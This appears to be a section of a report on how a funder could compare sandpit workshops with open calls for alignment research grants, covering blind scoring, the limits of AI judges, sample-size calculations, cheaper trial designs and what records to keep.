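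### What to measure, and when

| Outcome | When to measure it | How |
|---|---|---|
| New teams | At the proposal deadline | Check teams against the lists of collaborators from before the draw |
| Novelty | About two months later | Experts score every proposal without knowing its source |
| Work on unfunded ideas | After 6 and 12 months | Ask every unsuccessful team what it did and why |
| Quality of results | After three to five years | Experts score papers, proofs, code and reports of failure, again without knowing the source |
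| Spread | With each set of scores | Compare standard deviations and the number of very high scores |

The experts should score losing proposals as well as winning ones. A sandpit's mentors and an open call's panel choose differently, so comparing only the winners would not show whether a difference in quality came from the ideas or from how they were selected.

If most teams that lose an open call pursue their projects anyway, the call's grants probably added less than they seemed to. An unfunded sandpit team that drops its idea may have needed the money or may never have believed in the idea, so the funder has to ask the team why it stopped.

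### Scoring without knowing the source

Random assignment would remove the main weakness of Technopolis's blind comparison of ESRC grants, which was that applicants had chosen which scheme to enter. A proposal written after a week of pitching may still read differently from one written at a desk, so to keep assessors blind, an editor should put every proposal into the same one-page format and remove any mention of the event. Assessors can then guess where each proposal came from, and the blinding has failed if they are right much more than half the time.

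Each proposal needs several assessors because reviewers disagree so much. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), they often disagree because they care about different aspects of a proposal, not because they are incompetent.

AI judges would be much cheaper, and they are now fairly good at scoring overall quality. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 proposals correlated at 0.56, and the three best AI judges' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. But an average is easier to match than one person's scores. A third expert who agreed with each of the two as well as they agreed with each other would correlate at about 0.63 with their average, so the AI judges were slightly worse than another expert would be.

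AI judges look much weaker on novelty. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested automated judges against 25,139 expert ratings, and none correlated with the experts above 0.35 on any measure. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), two experts comparing how non-obvious research questions were agreed 60% of the time, but experts and AI judges agreed as little as 22% of the time. People should therefore score novelty, using AI to find the closest earlier work. *InsightPro* (2026) gave its two AI judges the same set of related papers for each proposal, which is worth doing with human assessors too.

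A funder comparing workshops with open calls has to wait for results, because a high score for a proposal doesn't guarantee good research. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out a randomly assigned idea about language models, written by either an expert or an AI model. Before anyone tried them, the AI ideas scored 5.8 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.9. Afterwards the scores were 4.7 and 4.9, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI model is now very old, so the result provides little evidence about today's AI, but most correlations between scores before and after the work were weak.

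Si and colleagues got statistically clear results from 43 projects by comparing how far each idea's score fell. This comparison adds the AI ideas' early lead to their later deficit, so it shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that the experts' ideas led to better research. It is therefore a poor model for a small trial of workshops against open calls.

### Why a full trial needs at least 35 sandpits

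Suppose the funder wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations in average quality, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of projects needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With d at 0.3, each group needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 projects. If each sandpit yields five projects, the funder needs 35 sandpits and 175 open-call projects.

That assumes the projects are independent, but projects from one sandpit tend to resemble one another, so five of them provide less information than five unrelated ones. If any two projects from the same sandpit have a correlation of r, the variance of the sandpit group's average grows by a factor of 1 + 4r. The open-call group's variance stays the same, so the first 2 in the formula becomes 2 + 4r. The table shows how many sandpits the trial would need, rounded up, with five open-call projects for each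 sandpit.

| Difference to detect | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 35 | 42 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Even these numbers would be enough only if assessors measured quality perfectly. If five assessors score each project about as consistently as the medical-school reviewers did, 64% of the variation in average scores reflects differences between the projects. Dividing 175 by 0.64 gives about 273 projects in each group, or 55 sandpits, before allowing for any correlation.

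The alignment field doesn't have enough people for a trial this size. Thirty-five sandpits and their matching open calls would need 1,750 participants, but one commenter guessed that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety. At £150,000 per sandpit and £25,000 per project, the trial would cost £14 million.

Differences in spread are harder still to detect. If scores are normally distributed, 175 projects in each group would be enough to detect a standard deviation about 24% larger in one group than the other. Detecting one 15% larger, roughly the gap in citations between highly novel and conventional papers, would take about 400 projects in each group. If sandpits doubled the share of major successes from 5% to 10%, the funder would need more than 430 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A much wider spread, like the threefold one in the imaginary portfolio B, could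 be detected with 20 in each group.

Trials of lotteries face similar limits. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, an analysis involving the Research on Research Institute, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) estimate what a trial in a British health programme would require. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 90% power would take 132 funded projects in each group, or 1,320 applications in total at a 20% success rate. They assume the programme could enter 180 applications a year, so making the grants would take more than seven years, and results would arrive around year 17. They guess that running the trial might cost £1 million on top of the grants.

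About ten of those 17 years go to publishing the research and getting treatments approved and into use, delays that alignment research mostly avoids. But even a funder that managed to run four sandpits a year would need almost nine years to run 35 and at least three more to get results, and by then few people would care how well a 2027 sandpit had worked.

### What three or four events can show

Four sandpits would give the funder 20 projects to compare with 20 from open calls. That is enough to detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. If the observed difference were 0.3, the 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.9, and the funder would not know which method was better. With three sandpits, the smallest detectable difference would rise to 1.0.

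That interval is also harder to calculate reliably with so few events. In *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials*, Candlish, Teare and colleagues (2018) simulated trials in which only one arm is treated in groups, as at a sandpit. With three to six small treatment groups and little similarity between members of the same group, none of the methods they tested was ideal. They cite earlier work recommending at least eight groups, and preferably 16.

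Four events could still show whether sandpits create new teams. If 16 of 20 sandpit teams were new and six of 20 open-call teams were, the difference would be 50 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 23 to 77. The funder would also learn how much a workshop costs, how many people drop out, and whether the sandpits are going badly enough to stop. Before the first event, it should write down which results would lead it to stop, because the people involved will enjoy the workshops and want to run more.

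### Cheaper designs

If a workshop has more suitable applicants than places, the funder can allocate the places by lottery and track both the winners and the losers. This costs almost nothing extra. It compares the workshop with whatever the losers would have done anyway. To compare it with an open call, the funder must also invite the losers to apply to one on the same topic. The organiser can give places to essential people without a draw, but the analysis must leave them out.

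Hawk and colleagues randomised places this way, but may have stopped counting co-authors too soon. In *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, Ginther and Na (2021) found that participants in the economists' workshop gained three additional co-authors before tenure. The funder should keep counting co-authors for years after a sandpit, because its effect might also be slow to appear.

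Assigning people to small groups at random within a workshop is easier still. Suppose a workshop has 24 participants, which makes 276 possible pairs, and the schedule puts half of those pairs in a small group together. At the rates Zajdela and colleagues found among strangers at Scialog, about 21 of the pairs who met would join the same team, compared with two of the others. Even one event could reveal a gap that large. To account for each person belonging to many pairs, the organiser would compare the observed gap with the gaps calculated under thousands of other schedules that the draw could have produced. This experiment, like one in which a random half of the groups write silently before they talk, tests how to arrange a workshop but not whether to hold one.

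Several funders could pool their results. If nine funders each ran one sandpit and a matching open call every year, they would reach 35 pairs in about four years. They would have to agree on outcomes and scoring before they start, and compare each sandpit only with its own open call, because topics differ. Stafford and colleagues point out that results from one funder's applicants may not hold for another's. Alignment would still be short of people, so most of the pooled sandpits would have to be in other fields.

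The funder can follow up unfunded ideas without running a new event, by emailing every losing team from past sandpits and open calls to ask what became of its idea. Winners and losers differ in quality unless chance separated them, as it did in New Zealand's lottery, so comparing them usually gives little evidence about the effect of the money. But if losing teams from sandpits keep working together as often as losing teams from open calls do, the new partnerships formed at sandpits are probably not just a way to get a grant.

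A funder can also run what Stafford and colleagues call a shadow experiment, in which a second process makes decisions that have no effect. An ordinary panel could score the sandpit's final proposals blind, while the mentors still decide what gets funded. If the panel would have funded the same projects, real-time review isn't helping unusual ideas get funded. If three reviewers each spent four hours on every proposal, scoring five from the sandpit and five from an open call would take 120 hours.

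The National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024) also mentions encouragement designs, which exclude nobody. For example, a funder could send personal invitations to a random half of eligible researchers. This works badly for small workshops. If an invitation raises attendance from 10% to 30%, it changes whether someone attends for only a fifth of the people invited, and the trial needs 25 times as many people as one in which assignment alone determines who attends.

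A funder could separate the quality of ideas from the quality of teams by using the method of Si and colleagues, with other researchers carrying out ideas from both workshops and open calls. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per project before computing costs. Forty projects would cost around $106,000. The ideas would have to be testable within a few months, which rules out a lot of speculative theory.

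An alignment funder planning a workshop should start by assigning places and groups at random, because it can do both as part of an event it would run anyway.

### What alignment funders should record now

Most alignment funders will never run a trial, but they can keep records that make a later comparison possible. The most important record is a list of all applicants, including rejected ones, with permission to contact them again, since nobody can reconstruct that list five years later.

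For each applicant, the funder should record existing collaborators and the reasons for the screening decision. It should keep each reviewer's scores, not just the average, so that an evaluator can measure how consistent the reviewers were. If it draws lots, it should save the full list of people in the draw and each person's chance of winning.

Workshop organisers should keep the group schedule and dated copies of each idea, from first sketch to final proposal. RCSA's records are a good model. For every Scialog conference, they show how well participants knew one another beforehand, which sessions they attended, whom they wrote proposals with, and which proposals won.

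Funders should also record how much of each project AI carried out, and which models the team used. Otherwise an evaluator in 2030 may credit a workshop with an improvement that came from better AI. Funders should ask both funded and rejected teams what became of each idea, six months and three years after each decision. With 100 teams and 15 minutes per team, each round takes 25 hours of staff time.
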